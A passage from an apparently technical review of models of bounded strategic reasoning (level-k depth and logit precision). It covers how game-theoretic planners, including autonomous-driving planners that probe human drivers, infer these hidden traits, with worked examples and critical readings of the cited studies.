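In the example game, this is (17 + 15)/2 − 1 = 15. B is much better against C and much worse against D, so Row has to weigh a large gain against a large loss. If one action were better in both columns, the value would be zero.

People took longer over games with a higher complexity index, with a correlation of 0.21 in the original experiment and 0.23 in the 500 new games. In the new games, people were also less sure that they had chosen well when the index was higher, with a correlation of 0.24. Their choices followed differences in expected payoff less closely in the more complex games.

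These results support the idea that the index measures difficulty, but all three correlations are weak, each accounting for only about 4 to 6 percent of the variation between games. The index accounts for a third of the variation in players' own η, while a similar regression explained only 2 percent of the variation in players' beliefs about others' precision. Two features had the opposite effect from what the researchers expected. For instance, the index rises with the player's own highest payoff, which the researchers expected to make a game easier. This may be an effect of scale. If people respond to relative differences in payoff, η per point will be lower in games with large payoffs, even if those games are no harder.

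### Taking a precision from one game to another

A planner that measures λ in one situation and uses it in another can be wrong even about the same person. Suppose a person has λ = 0.20 in a simple game, with payoffs measured in cents. They pick the better of two actions 88 percent of the time when it is worth ten cents more. If a more complex game halves their λ, they pick the better action only 73 percent of the time for the same ten-cent difference. A planner that kept the old value would predict mistakes 12 percent of the time instead of 27 percent. It might also attribute frequent mistakes to carelessness when the cause was the difficulty of the game.

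Adjusting λ for complexity would help, but the complexity index can only be calculated from a table of known payoffs. Zhu and colleagues point out that in real life the outcomes, the opponent's intentions and even the available strategies can be unclear. Players in their experiment could earn at most 50 cents on top of a fixed fee. If Alaoui and Penta are right about incentives, people might reason further when more is at stake. The experiment did not test whether higher stakes would also make them more precise.

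Zhu and colleagues compared games rather than people, so their estimates, like Wright and Leyton-Brown's, describe groups of players. A low η can therefore mean that people made mistakes, or that they disagreed about the best action, perhaps because some disliked risk more than others. The study also does not show whether people who are unusually precise in an easy game remain so in a difficult one. If they do, a planner could keep one estimate for each person and adjust it to the situation.

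## Inferring depth and precision during an interaction

To track a person's depth k and precision λ, a planner can add them to the state as hidden variables, θ = (k, λ). The state becomes (s, θ), where s contains everything physical, such as the positions and speeds of the cars. The planner can observe or at least measure s, but it never observes θ.

Before the interaction starts, the planner works out how each type of person would act. Working up from level 0, it computes Q_k(s, a), the total payoff that a level-k person expects from action a in situation s if everyone else is at level k − 1. The logit formula then converts these values into a policy for each type θ, which gives the probability π_θ(a | s) of each action.

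During the interaction, the policy supplies the likelihood. When the planner sees the person choose action a in situation s, it updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ π_θ(a | s) b(θ).

It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over θ using the new probabilities. Most of the computing happens in advance, and each update needs only one multiplication per value of θ and a rescaling.

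### A merge with four types of driver

Suppose a car is trying to merge in front of another driver, who can yield or go. Level-0 drivers press on regardless of others. A level-1 driver expects the merging car to press on, so yielding has a utility 2 higher than going. A level-2 driver expects the merging car to give way, so going has a utility 2 higher than yielding. The driver is either level-1 or level-2, with a λ of either 0.5 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely at first.

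| Driver | Chance of yielding | Probability at the start | After one yield | After two yields | After a yield and a go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, λ = 0.5 | 73% | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Level 1, λ = 1 | 88% | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Level 2, λ = 0.5 | 27% | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Level 2, λ = 1 | 12% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

One yield raises the probability of level 1 from 0.50 to 0.81, and a second raises it to 0.94. If the driver yields and then goes, the probability of level 1 returns to 0.50, but the probability that λ is 0.5 rises to 0.65. In this example, the driver's most frequent action is evidence about level. Evidence about precision comes from how consistently the driver chooses that action, so it requires more than one choice.

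Suppose a clean merge is worth 10, a conflict −30 and waiting 0. Merging is better than waiting only if the other driver has more than a 75 percent chance of yielding. After the driver yields once, the planner estimates the chance of another yield at about 70 percent, which makes merging worth about −2.1, so it plans to wait. After a second yield, the estimate rises to about 78 percent and merging is worth about 1.4, so the planner switches to merging.

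If the lane ends after two observations, the best plan is to watch twice and merge only if the driver yields both times. The driver does so 35 percent of the time, so the plan's expected value at the start is about 0.5, compared with −10 for merging immediately. If the lane continued and waiting still carried no penalty, waiting for a third yield would be even better.

Averaging over θ affects when the planner merges. After one yield, the most likely driver is level 1 with λ = 1, who yields 88 percent of the time. A planner that treated this best guess as certain would value merging at 5.2 and merge too early. Even a planner that knew the driver was level 1 would need to consider λ, because merging is worth about −0.8 if λ is 0.5.

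### Learning precision from repeated choices

A planner can also let λ take any positive value. Guo and Gmytrasiewicz (2011), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality of Agents During Interactions*, showed that the update is then simple if a person faces the same choice repeatedly and the planner knows what each action is worth to them. With a suitable prior, the planner only has to remember the number of choices it has seen, n, and a running total of the payoffs of the chosen actions, u. Its belief about λ always has the form

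f(λ) ∝ exp(λu) / [Σ_a exp(λu(a))]ⁿ,

and each new choice adds one to n and the payoff of the chosen action to u.

In their example, a person chooses among actions worth 0, 2 and 10. The planner begins with a nearly flat belief about λ, with an average of 10. The average rises only to 10.2 if the person picks the best action three times, but falls to 0.11 if they pick each action once. The payoffs are so far apart that someone with λ = 1 would pick the best action more than 99.9 percent of the time, so good choices barely distinguish a fairly precise person from a perfect one. A bad choice, however, makes high values of λ very unlikely.

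Although the prior is nearly flat, it implies a 98.8 percent probability of the best action before the planner has observed any choices. A lower starting probability might be better for a driving planner, which has to predict strangers.

This shortcut fails when payoffs can take any value in a range, as they do when cars are moving, because a few running totals can no longer summarise the earlier choices. The planner then has to approximate. It can do so by keeping a separate probability for each of a few values of λ, as in the merging example.

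### Models of a person who is modelling the planner

In the merging example, each θ comes with a ready-made policy, and the planner doesn't consider what the other driver has seen or learned. But people may know things that the planner doesn't, and may change their beliefs as they watch the planner act. The interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, which dates from 2005, allows for this by including a model of the other person in the state. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011), this model can be as simple as a fixed probability for each action, or it can include the person's goals, their beliefs about the world, and their own model of the planner.

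An I-POMDP's belief update adds two steps to the update in an ordinary POMDP. The planner predicts the other person's action under each model of that person it considers possible. It also works out what the person would have observed and how that would have changed their beliefs.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a two-player game in which one door hides a prize and the other a tiger. Opening the prize door has a payoff of 10, and opening the tiger's door has a payoff of −100. Each turn, a player can open a door or listen for a growl, which has a payoff of −1. The growl comes from the correct side 85 percent of the time. When either player opens a door, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door on the next turn, so earlier growls no longer help to locate it. A planner that treats the other player as noise might assume a 20 percent chance on every turn that the other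 player opens a door.

Suppose the other player ignores the planner, considers only the next payoff, and opens a door when at least 90 percent sure where the tiger is. One growl makes the player 85 percent sure, and two matching growls 97 percent. The player will therefore listen on the first two turns and open a door on the third if the growls matched, which happens 74.5 percent of the time. A planner that models what the other player has heard can use its own information before the other player opens a door and makes that information worthless.

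The nesting of models in an I-POMDP has to end at some level. At level 0, a person plans without modelling anyone and treats other people's actions as noise. A level-1 person has beliefs about level-0 models of others, a level-2 person has beliefs about models up to level 1, and so on. If the noise at level 0 is random choice, a level-0 person in an I-POMDP corresponds to a level-1 person in the level-k model.

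The computation required grows exponentially with depth. If the planner considers M models of the other person, it has to solve a planning problem for each. At higher levels, each modelled person also considers M models of the planner, which add further planning problems. With l levels, the number of ordinary POMDPs to solve is of order M^l. If M is 10, one level requires solving about ten POMDPs and three levels about a thousand. Each POMDP can also be very hard to solve, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps planned ahead.

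Sampling and simplifying assumptions can reduce the computation required. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) represents the nested beliefs by random samples. This reduces the computation needed to track beliefs, but not the number of possible plans. *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions* (Hoang and Low, 2013) assumes that the other person can see the whole physical situation and believes that the planner can too. Neither then needs beliefs about what the other has observed, so the planner can compute one policy for each level and reuse it. The computation needed to predict the other person then grows only in proportion to depth. The merging example uses the same simplification, which is reasonable on an open road but not where a parked truck blocks one driver's view.

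### Adding error to the nested models

In the original I-POMDP, a person modelled as rational never makes a mistake, so every suboptimal action has zero probability. One slip would make the planner permanently rule out the correct model of that person. In another version of their paper, Guo and Gmytrasiewicz solved this by adding λ to the model and using the logit formula to predict the person's actions. The planner still chooses the best action. They acknowledge that the full update is quite difficult to compute in realistic cases.

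Prashant Doshi and colleagues had already used an I-POMDP with quantal response to describe people who reason up to two levels deep. *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games* (Qu, Doshi and Goodie, 2012) extended the model to three levels, using data from games in which players decided whether to stay or move and one player's gain was the other's loss. Participants believed they were playing against a person, but their opponent followed a fixed strategy. Some opponents were short-sighted, others predicted what the participant would do, and a third type reasoned one level further.

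Earlier studies had generally found that people reason at most one level deep about each other, but play in these games was more consistent with three levels. Qu and colleagues attribute this to competition, which makes a game simpler to think about. Their count starts from a short-sighted opponent, while the level-k model starts from a random one, so the levels do not correspond exactly.

The participants learned slowly about their opponents. To describe this, Qu and colleagues changed Bayes' rule by raising the likelihood to a power γ:

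b′(model) ∝ b(model) × P(evidence | model)^γ.

Bayes' rule corresponds to γ = 1, but the fitted values ranged from 0.05 to 0.22, depending on the opponent. This means participants needed roughly five to twenty observations to change their beliefs as much as Bayes' rule would after one. A planner that expects people to work out its intentions from one or two actions may therefore be too optimistic.

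The model predicted people's scores much better than random choice did, and better than a model in which participants only tracked how often the opponent had made each choice. Adding a second λ, so that participants expected their opponent to make mistakes too, made a significant improvement in only one of four comparisons.

### Planning horizons in a game of trust

Depth of reasoning about others is different from how many moves ahead a person plans. Hula, Montague and Dayan (2018; first published 2015) estimated both from a repeated exchange game in *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange*. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units of money and can send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much of the tripled amount to return.

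Each player in the model has a level, a planning horizon of zero, two or seven further rounds, and a guilt parameter α of 0, 0.4 or 1. Guilt reduces the value of earning more than the partner:

utility = own payoff − α × max(own payoff − partner's payoff, 0).

Even a level-0 player tries to infer the partner's guilt. A level-1 player also considers what the partner is inferring about them, and a level-2 player interprets the partner's actions assuming that the partner does this too. Hula and colleagues made the calculation manageable by sampling possible futures at random instead of working through all of them. For plans two rounds ahead, this was about 200 times as fast as the earlier method.

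In simulations, level-1 trustees often returned more than a fair share at first so that the investor would think them prone to guilt and send more. Trustees who planned seven rounds ahead could keep this up for much of the game before taking more for themselves. Those who planned two rounds ahead started taking more too early and built up less trust. Level-2 investors could usually detect this strategy, but those who planned only two rounds ahead were still exploited by level-1 trustees who planned seven.

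Hula and colleagues then checked whether they could recover known parameters from simulated games. They recovered guilt reliably but tended to overestimate the trustees' level. They also often mistook far-sighted investors for short-sighted ones when the trustee was short-sighted, because planning ahead gained the investor nothing with such a partner.

The real data came from 195 pairs. All the investors were healthy volunteers. The trustees included strangers, people the investor had briefly met, people diagnosed with borderline personality disorder, and people of lower socioeconomic status. With the amounts sorted into five categories, the fitted model gave a typical choice a probability of about 31 percent, compared with 20 percent for random choice. Hula and colleagues fitted each person's parameters to the same ten choices they used to test the model, so 31 percent probably overstates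 how well it would predict new ones. An earlier model with a fixed two-round horizon had not fitted the trustees significantly better than chance.

Investors who played with trustees from the last two groups had significantly shorter estimated horizons than those who played with strangers from the main comparison group. Hula and colleagues interpret the horizon as a measure of how consistently a person plays, which an erratic partner can disrupt. But their simulations show that a far-sighted investor may only look short-sighted with such a partner. In either case, a horizon estimated with one partner may be wrong for another.

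In this study, researchers estimated hidden variables after the game was over, which is easier than estimating them during play, as a planner would have to. The players in the model infer only each other's guilt, and assume that their partner is one level below them and has the same planning horizon. Hula and colleagues write that letting players infer each other's level and horizon as well would be far harder. They also fixed the precision at 1/3 for everyone. Even with these simplifications, computing the first move could take up to two minutes with 25,000 sampled futures, which is much too slow for a car in traffic.

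### An opponent whose level keeps changing

Tian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory*, built a program that plays matching pennies against a person, estimates the person's level during play and acts on the estimate. The person tries to match the program's choice of left or right.

A level-0 person copies the program's last choice, expecting the program to repeat it. A level-0 program picks the opposite of the person's last choice, on the assumption that the person will repeat it. Each higher level best responds to the level below. The program assumes that people make their level's choice 95 percent of the time, a rate that Tian and colleagues fixed in advance. This corresponds to a λ of 1.5 with payoffs of 1 and −1.

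Unlike the driver in the merging example, the person can change level after every round, with probabilities that depend on whether they have just won or lost. The belief update therefore includes an extra sum. If r is the result of the last round, then

b′(θ′) ∝ π_θ′(a | s) Σ_θ P(θ′ | θ, r) b(θ).

People may differ in how they change level, so the program also estimates four transition probabilities for each person. Each probability can take one of five values, which makes 625 combinations. The program then usually makes the choice that would beat the one it predicts the person will make, with some randomness so that the person can't easily work out what it is doing.

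Thirty volunteers each played 150 rounds against this program and 150 against one that chose at random, in random order and without knowing that the two were different. The adaptive program finished ahead of 27 of the 30 volunteers, and its average lead kept growing during the game. The random program's average score stayed close to zero, as theory predicts.

The program had clearly found patterns it could exploit, but this is weaker evidence that people were moving between levels of reasoning. After a win, levels 0 and 3 repeat their last choice and levels 1 and 2 switch. After a loss, levels 0 and 1 switch and levels 2 and 3 repeat. All higher levels behave like one of these four, so in every round the program is in effect predicting whether the person will repeat or switch. A program that learned each person's habits after wins and losses might do as well without any theory of reasoning.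 Claude Shannon described a machine of this kind in 1953, and a similar one by D. W. Hagelbarger won 53 percent of 9,795 plays. Tian and colleagues did not test their program against such a method on the same people.

### Limited computation as the hidden variable

The logit formula does not account for how hard the best action is to find. Suppose a person in a maze heads for a distant exit when the route to it is obvious, but settles for a less valuable exit when that route is equally long and harder to work out. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the formula with a single λ would predict the same behaviour.

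Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, use a different hidden variable, the number of steps a person's search runs before they act. They call this the inference budget, β. If η describes how often a person or group uses each budget, the probability of an action is

P(a | s) = Σ_β P(β | η) π(a | s, β).

Running a separate search for every budget would take a lot of computation, so Jacob and colleagues use search methods that can stop at any point and give the best answer so far. One run up to the largest budget then provides the predictions for all the smaller ones.

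Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze. It recovered these search budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44 percent of the agents' next moves, compared with 20 percent for a logit model. However, the agents followed exactly the model being fitted, so this result doesn't show whether the method works on people.

The second test used 46,994 rounds of a game in which one person describes a colour so that another can pick it out of three. Here the budget is the number of times speaker and listener take each other's reasoning into account, so it measures depth of reasoning about others. The fitted budgets suggest that the least successful pairs used words literally, while speakers in better pairs sometimes considered how the listener would understand them. But the model with budgets identified the intended colour only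 about as often as simpler models did. When Jacob and colleagues grouped players by skill, it was right 84.0 percent of the time, compared with 83.9 percent for a model with a variable precision and 83.3 percent for one that took every description literally.

In chess, the budget is the number of positions a search program examines before choosing a move. With budgets fitted to groups of players, the model predicted 44.2 percent of human moves. A model that instead varied how much players relied on search over habit predicted 43.8 percent, and a neural network that imitated people without search predicted 42.1 percent. These gains are small, but the fitted budgets varied sensibly, rising with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. The increase against stronger opponents fits Alaoui and Penta's proposal that people think further when it seems worth the effort. It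 may also arise simply because strong players usually face other strong players.

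## A driving planner that probes for human depth and precision

A planner that only observes another driver may go a long time without useful evidence. While two cars are far apart, a driver who would yield and one who would not both keep a steady speed, so Bayes' rule hardly changes the planner's belief. The planner can get evidence sooner by doing something to which the two kinds of driver would react differently, such as edging towards the other car's lane. In *Anytime Game-Theoretic Planning with Active Reasoning About Humans' Latent States*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) designed a planner that treats a driver's depth and precision as hidden states and rates each action partly by how much the driver's reaction should reveal about them.

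### Leading, watching and probing

Many driving planners don't infer anything about the other driver, because they assume that the driver will accommodate the car. They treat the encounter as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader acts and a follower best responds. If F(a) is the follower's best response to the leader's action a, the leader chooses the action that maximises

u_leader(a, F(a)).

The controller tested in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses an input that fixes in advance which car leads. If the automated car leads, the controller treats merging as safe whenever braking is the other driver's best reply, even if that driver hasn't noticed the automated car or expects it to back off.

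Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, saw this problem in simulation. When their planner assumed the human would adjust to its planned path, it tried to merge before it had finished overtaking, and the cars collided, so they left that assumption out of the short-range planning. For the next five seconds, their planner solves a game in which the human reacts only to the car's current action, with logit noise. The car overtook the human when the precision was 1 but stayed behind when it was below 0.3, because a less predictable driver made overtaking riskier. However, the planner used the same precision for every driver and could not learn that a particular driver would not give way.

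Level-k planners do learn about individual drivers. Tian, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicle Control at Roundabouts*, distinguish cautious from aggressive drivers. If p is the probability that a driver is aggressive, the planner updates it after each informative action to

p′ = (1 − β)p + βx,

where x is 1 if the action looked aggressive and 0 if it looked cautious. With β = 0.2, one cautious action lowers p from 0.5 to 0.4. The planner then treats the likelier type as certain, which ignores the remaining doubt. In states where both types would do the same thing, it leaves p unchanged. *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) uses Bayesian inference instead, starting from equal probabilities for levels 1 and 2, and applies it to intersections, overtaking and forced merges.

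These planners learn passively from what the other driver does, but a merging car may not have time for that. Lin and Tian (2025) point out in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* that a short ramp forces a quick decision while other drivers' intentions are still partly hidden.

In 2016, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues had already built a car that probes drivers. According to Tian and colleagues, that car still modelled every driver as a follower and placed no explicit limit on the danger of a probe. Tian's planner also probes drivers, but it models them as quantal level-k and limits the probability of a collision.

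### Six kinds of driver

In Tian and colleagues' task, an automated car has to merge into a human driver's lane. Five numbers describe the physical situation: each car's position along the road, each car's speed, and how far the automated car has moved sideways. Rounding these to a grid gives 345,600 possible situations. The reward in each combines features such as safety, comfort and progress.

The planner considers drivers at levels 1 and 2 with a λ of 0.5, 0.8 or 1, which makes six types. For each type it calculates the value of every situation by dynamic programming. It starts with provisional values and repeatedly replaces them using

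V_k(s) ← max_a E[r(s′) + γV_k(s′)],

where s′ is the next situation and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. The average is over the other car's actions, which follow the level k − 1 policy with the same λ. Once the values stop changing, the logit formula turns them into choice probabilities.

This model assumes that people expect others to be exactly as precise as themselves. It also assumes that people choose imperfectly at every step but plan as if they will make no mistakes later, since the formula takes the maximum over their own future actions.

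The behaviour assumed for level 0 determines how drivers at the higher levels behave. A level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary obstacles. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019) interprets this as an aggressive driver who assumes that everyone else will yield. A level-1 driver therefore gives way, and a level-2 driver, who expects to meet a level-1 driver, pushes ahead, as in the earlier merging example. In the roundabout study, level-0 and level-2 drivers behaved so similarly that the researchers dropped level 0 as a separate type.

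When a level-1 driver meets a level-2 driver, the merge goes smoothly because one yields and the other goes. Two level-1 drivers can get stuck waiting for each other, and two level-2 drivers may collide. The result in this model depends on whether the other driver behaves as expected, so thinking one step further doesn't make someone a better driver.

### A reward for learning

In principle, a planner that solves its POMDP exactly needs no added incentive to probe, because its plans already allow it to change its actions after seeing how the other driver reacts. In the earlier example of yielding and stubborn drivers, nudging was worthwhile only because the planner could adapt in this way. If it had to commit to nudging twice and then merging whatever happened, the plan would be worth −36, and dropping back would look better.

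Finding the best reaction to every possible observation takes too much computation for a moving car. Tian and colleagues therefore have their planner compare fixed sequences of actions, carry out the first action of the best sequence, and plan again. This is much faster, but it undervalues nudges in the way the example shows. To compensate, the planner adds a reward for gaining information.

It measures uncertainty by entropy, H(b) = −Σ b(s) log b(s), which is zero when the planner is certain and highest when all possibilities are equally likely. The expected information from action a is the amount by which entropy should fall:

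I(b, a) = H(b) − Σ_o P(o | b, a) H(b_o),

where b_o is the belief after observation o. The planner then maximises its ordinary reward plus w × I(b, a). The weight w is proportional to H(b), so the planner has less incentive to probe as it becomes more certain.

Suppose a driver is equally likely to be level 1 or level 2, and that a nudge makes level-1 drivers slow down 80 percent of the time and level-2 drivers 20 percent. The entropy is 1 bit before the nudge and 0.72 bits after either reaction, so the nudge yields 0.28 bits of information. Staying in lane yields none if both types react to it identically. Once the planner is 95 percent sure that the driver is level 1, the same nudge yields only 0.06 bits. The weight has also fallen by then, so the reward for nudging is about one seventeenth of what it was.

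### Limiting the risk of a collision

A reward for information could encourage dangerous probes, so the planner rules out actions that are too likely to lead to a collision. It looks eight half-second steps ahead and requires the probability that the cars overlap to stay below 1/160 at each step, which limits the total collision probability over the four seconds to at most 5 percent. This bound applies to a planned sequence that the planner can abandon after half a second, so it isn't the car's actual crash rate. If no action meets the limit, the planner chooses the one that exceeds it by the least.

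The planner calculates these probabilities from its six driver types, so the limit is only as reliable as that model. It is not guaranteed to hold for a driver who behaves like none of the six.

Comparing every sequence of eight actions would still take too long, so the planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures at random and spends more time on sequences that have done well or that it has rarely tried. Each branch of the tree stores a sequence of actions, its average reward, and how often the planner has tried it. At the end of a simulated sequence, the planner looks up the precomputed value of the resulting situation for each possible human level, assuming that the automated car will keep playing one level above the human. It then averages these values, weighted by its belief about the human's level.

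The search can stop at any moment and return the best action found so far, which is what "anytime" in the paper's title means. On a laptop, the planner produced eight decisions per second.

### Simulated drivers and ten real ones

Tian and colleagues compared their planner with two others. One was the same planner without the reward for information, so it learned passively. The other was Fisac and colleagues' planner, which treats the human as a follower.

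In the first scenario, the automated car and a simulated level-1 driver started side by side at 12 metres per second. The probing planner nudged into the lane, detected that the driver was cautious, and merged sooner than the passive one. In the second, a level-2 driver started behind the automated car. The probing planner nudged, detected an aggressive reaction and gave way, while the follower planner began a dangerous merge. Over 50 simulations of each scenario, the probing planner had the shortest average time to merge.

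A larger test used 100 simulations for each combination of level and λ, with random starting positions. A simulation counted as a success if it avoided both a collision and a deadlock. The probing and passive planners each succeeded more than 95 percent of the time in every case. The follower planner did well against level-1 drivers, who usually give way, but its success rate fell as their precision fell. It did noticeably worse against level-2 drivers.

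Probing therefore saved time, but these success rates give little reason to think it also made the merge safer. It is also unclear how much of the advantage over the follower planner came from inferring the driver's type, since Tian and colleagues attribute the high success rates partly to the collision limit, which both inferring planners used.

Ten people then drove the other car in a simulator, using a pedal to control its speed. Each person drove the first scenario three times with each planner. Both inferring planners were safer than the follower planner. The probing planner collected less reward in the first few steps because of its nudges, but more reward later. With only 30 merges per planner, even a planner that never failed in them could have a true failure rate as high as about 10 percent.

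The planner classed about 60 percent of the participants as level 1, and most of them as having a λ of 0.8. With so few participants, the share of level-1 drivers in a wider population could be anywhere from about a quarter to almost nine tenths. The classifications also can't be checked against a correct answer, as they could be for the simulated drivers. The λ also depends on the reward scale the researchers assumed.

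Tian and colleagues note that the 60 percent agrees with an experiment on other games. This agreement may mean little, because a level-1 player in those experiments usually responds to someone who chooses at random, while a level-1 driver here responds to someone who barges ahead. A driver who yields out of politeness, or because the law requires it, would also be classed as level 1 without having reasoned about anyone.

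### What a probe assumes about people

The simulated drivers used the same six policies that the planner had stored, so the planner only had to work out which type it was facing, and it had the right predictions for each. Real drivers aren't limited to those six policies. The tests with people in a simulator provide some evidence that the method still works, but they covered only one scenario, in which the person started level with the automated car. None of the people tested it from behind, where the simulated level-2 driver had caused trouble for the follower planner.

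The planner also assumed that level and precision stay constant during the merge, which is more plausible over a few seconds than over a whole journey. For repeated encounters, Tian and colleagues suggest letting the hidden states change with probabilities that the planner learns, as the penny-matching program did.

Another problem with probing is that the planner gains more at the expense of cautious drivers than aggressive ones. The reward for information is highest when the planner knows nothing about a driver, so it has the most reason to nudge drivers it has never encountered. A cautious driver may brake for the nudge, then have to brake again when the car, having learned that this driver yields, merges in front. An aggressive driver keeps the right of way.

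A designer can reduce this by including other people's inconvenience in the reward. Fisac and colleagues mention one possibility, a penalty for making other vehicles manoeuvre abruptly. The collision limit doesn't account for inconvenience, because a nudge can be safe and still unpleasant. Drivers might also stop yielding once they realise that automated cars test them. The planner can't anticipate this, because its simulated drivers react to the cars' positions and speeds and never revise their opinion of the automated car.

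### Changing lanes among drivers outside the model

In *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions*, Dai, Bae and Isele adapted the method to denser traffic in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator. Their planner stores the value of each action at each level and calculates the choice probabilities while driving, so it can use any λ without storing another policy. It considers up to two nearby drivers and assumes the rest keep a constant speed. One of its five actions is a deliberate signal, a move of half a metre towards the other lane at the same speed.

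Dai and colleagues first checked whether the planner could identify the levels of simulated quantal level-k drivers. With one driver and half a second of computing time per decision, it favoured the correct level in 87.5 percent of cases with the reward for information and 81 percent without. With two drivers, the figures were 82.5 and 79.8 percent. More computing time made little difference. The planner could already infer levels fairly well by watching, and probing improved its accuracy by a few percentage points.

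The lane-change test was harder because the other drivers used a standard formula for keeping a distance from the car in front, rather than the level-k model. In half of the runs, they also yielded when the automated car came close. A stopped vehicle 100 metres ahead forced the automated car to change lanes. Dai and colleagues compared their planner, with and without the reward for information, with NNMPC, which predicts other cars' paths with a neural network. Each planner was tested in 50 runs each with one, two and six other cars. A timeout meant the automated car waited too long or got too close to the stopped vehicle without merging.

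| Planner | Average seconds to merge, with 1, 2 and 6 other cars | Collisions in 150 runs | Timeouts in 150 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reward for information | 5.5, 7.5, 10.2 | 7 | 4 |
| Without reward for information | 7.0, 9.0, 12.6 | 15 | 11 |
| NNMPC | 20.1, 24.7, 31.5 | 3 | 8 |

The reward for information reduced failures from 26 to 11, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. This is better evidence for probing than the earlier simulations, because here the planner's model of the other drivers was wrong. The error was not large, though, since drivers who either yield or don't are quite similar to the model's cautious and aggressive types.

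The probing planner merged about three times as fast as NNMPC and failed equally often. But more of its failures were collisions, which most people would consider worse than missing a chance to merge. Dai and colleagues suggest adding a limit on the probability of a collision. That limit might also reduce the planner's speed advantage.

### Adding attitudes to risk

Drivers may also differ in how they treat uncertain outcomes. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) combines quantal level-k with cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model in which people give too much weight to unlikely outcomes and too little to likely ones. A Markov game is played over many steps, and the players' actions at each step jointly determine the next situation.

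In their simulations, a person who thinks a good outcome has probability p gives it the weight

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ), with γ = 0.5.

If there are only two possible outcomes, the bad one gets the remaining weight. Someone who thinks the other person will yield with probability 0.9 acts as if it were 0.59, which makes them more cautious. Someone who thinks the probability is 0.1 acts as if it were 0.20, which makes them more daring.

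Two simulated people had to leave a room by different doors without bumping into each other or the furniture. In this simulation, a level-0 person is a follower who accommodates the other's next move. This reverses the meaning of the higher levels. A level-1 person expects a follower and is aggressive, while a level-2 person expects aggression and is cautious. A planner that used this level-0 model on the road would probably classify the cautious drivers in the merging study as level 2.

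Without the distorted probabilities, pairs of level-1 people failed most often, because each expected the other to yield, while pairs with one level-1 and one level-2 person succeeded most often. The distortion made level-1 people less confident that others would yield, and their success rate rose significantly. It made level-2 people too hopeful that others would yield, so pairs that included one did worse.

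The researchers also tried to infer each simulated person's rewards, γ and level from 100 simulated pairs of walks. They identified the level correctly for 86 percent of the people in one role and 92 percent in the other. The inferred rewards had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true ones, compared with 0.54 for a method that ignored limited reasoning and attitudes to risk. But the walks came from the same model that their method was fitting, with precision fixed at 1, so the results don't show whether it works on real people.

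### Levels inside a learned driving model

In the planners above, researchers choose the rewards and the list of driver types by hand. *REWAM* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a level-k structure inside a model that learns from recorded driving. One neural network predicts how the scene ahead of the car will develop. Two others generate actions, one for the automated car and one for everybody else. At each level, these two networks predict what each vehicle will do given the actions predicted for the others at the level below. The calculation stops after a fixed number of levels, so the model doesn't need to find an equilibrium.

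Depth is a setting in this system, which does not infer it for each driver. Ma and colleagues train the networks at every level to reproduce the same recorded actions, so levels 1 and 2 do not represent cautious and aggressive drivers. Each further level predicts those actions again, using a better guess about what everyone else will do.

They tested the model on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from driving logs that combines safety, comfort and progress into a score out of 100.

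| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 90.03 | 90.48 | 90.55 | 90.64 | 90.64 |

DriveLaW, the model they built on, scored 89.1. About 0.9 points of the improvement were therefore already present at level 1, and the deeper levels added another 0.6. That 0.6 may not come entirely from depth, because the researchers produced each deeper model by training the level-1 model further.

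Reasoning about others should help most where vehicles get in each other's way. The model beat DriveLaW by 4.6 points in the 553 scenes with the most intense interaction, which made up under 5 percent of the total, and by 1.5 points in scenes with no interaction. Ma and colleagues take this as strong support for modelling how drivers respond to each other, but the rest of their results show the pattern less clearly. The advantage over DriveLaW was smallest, at 0.6 points, in scenes with medium interaction. The advantage over DiffusionDrive, another learned planner, was 2.5 points in the most interactive scenes and 2.9 in scenes with no interaction. The large gain over DriveLaW in the most interactive scenes may partly reflect a particular weakness of that planner.

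## Are depth and precision stable traits of a person?

A planner that infers a driver's level during a merge needs that level to last only a few seconds. If levels lasted longer, the planner could reuse its estimate at the next roundabout, or with the same driver a week later, without watching or probing again. But if people change level from one situation to the next, a planner that relies on its old estimate will be confident in a wrong level.

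The planner doesn't have to keep its old estimate or discard it completely. Suppose that when the situation changes, a person keeps the same type θ with probability ρ, and otherwise takes a new type at random from the population. If b(θ) is the planner's old belief and f(θ) is the share of type θ in the population, the planner should start the new encounter with

b′(θ) = ρb(θ) + (1 − ρ)f(θ).

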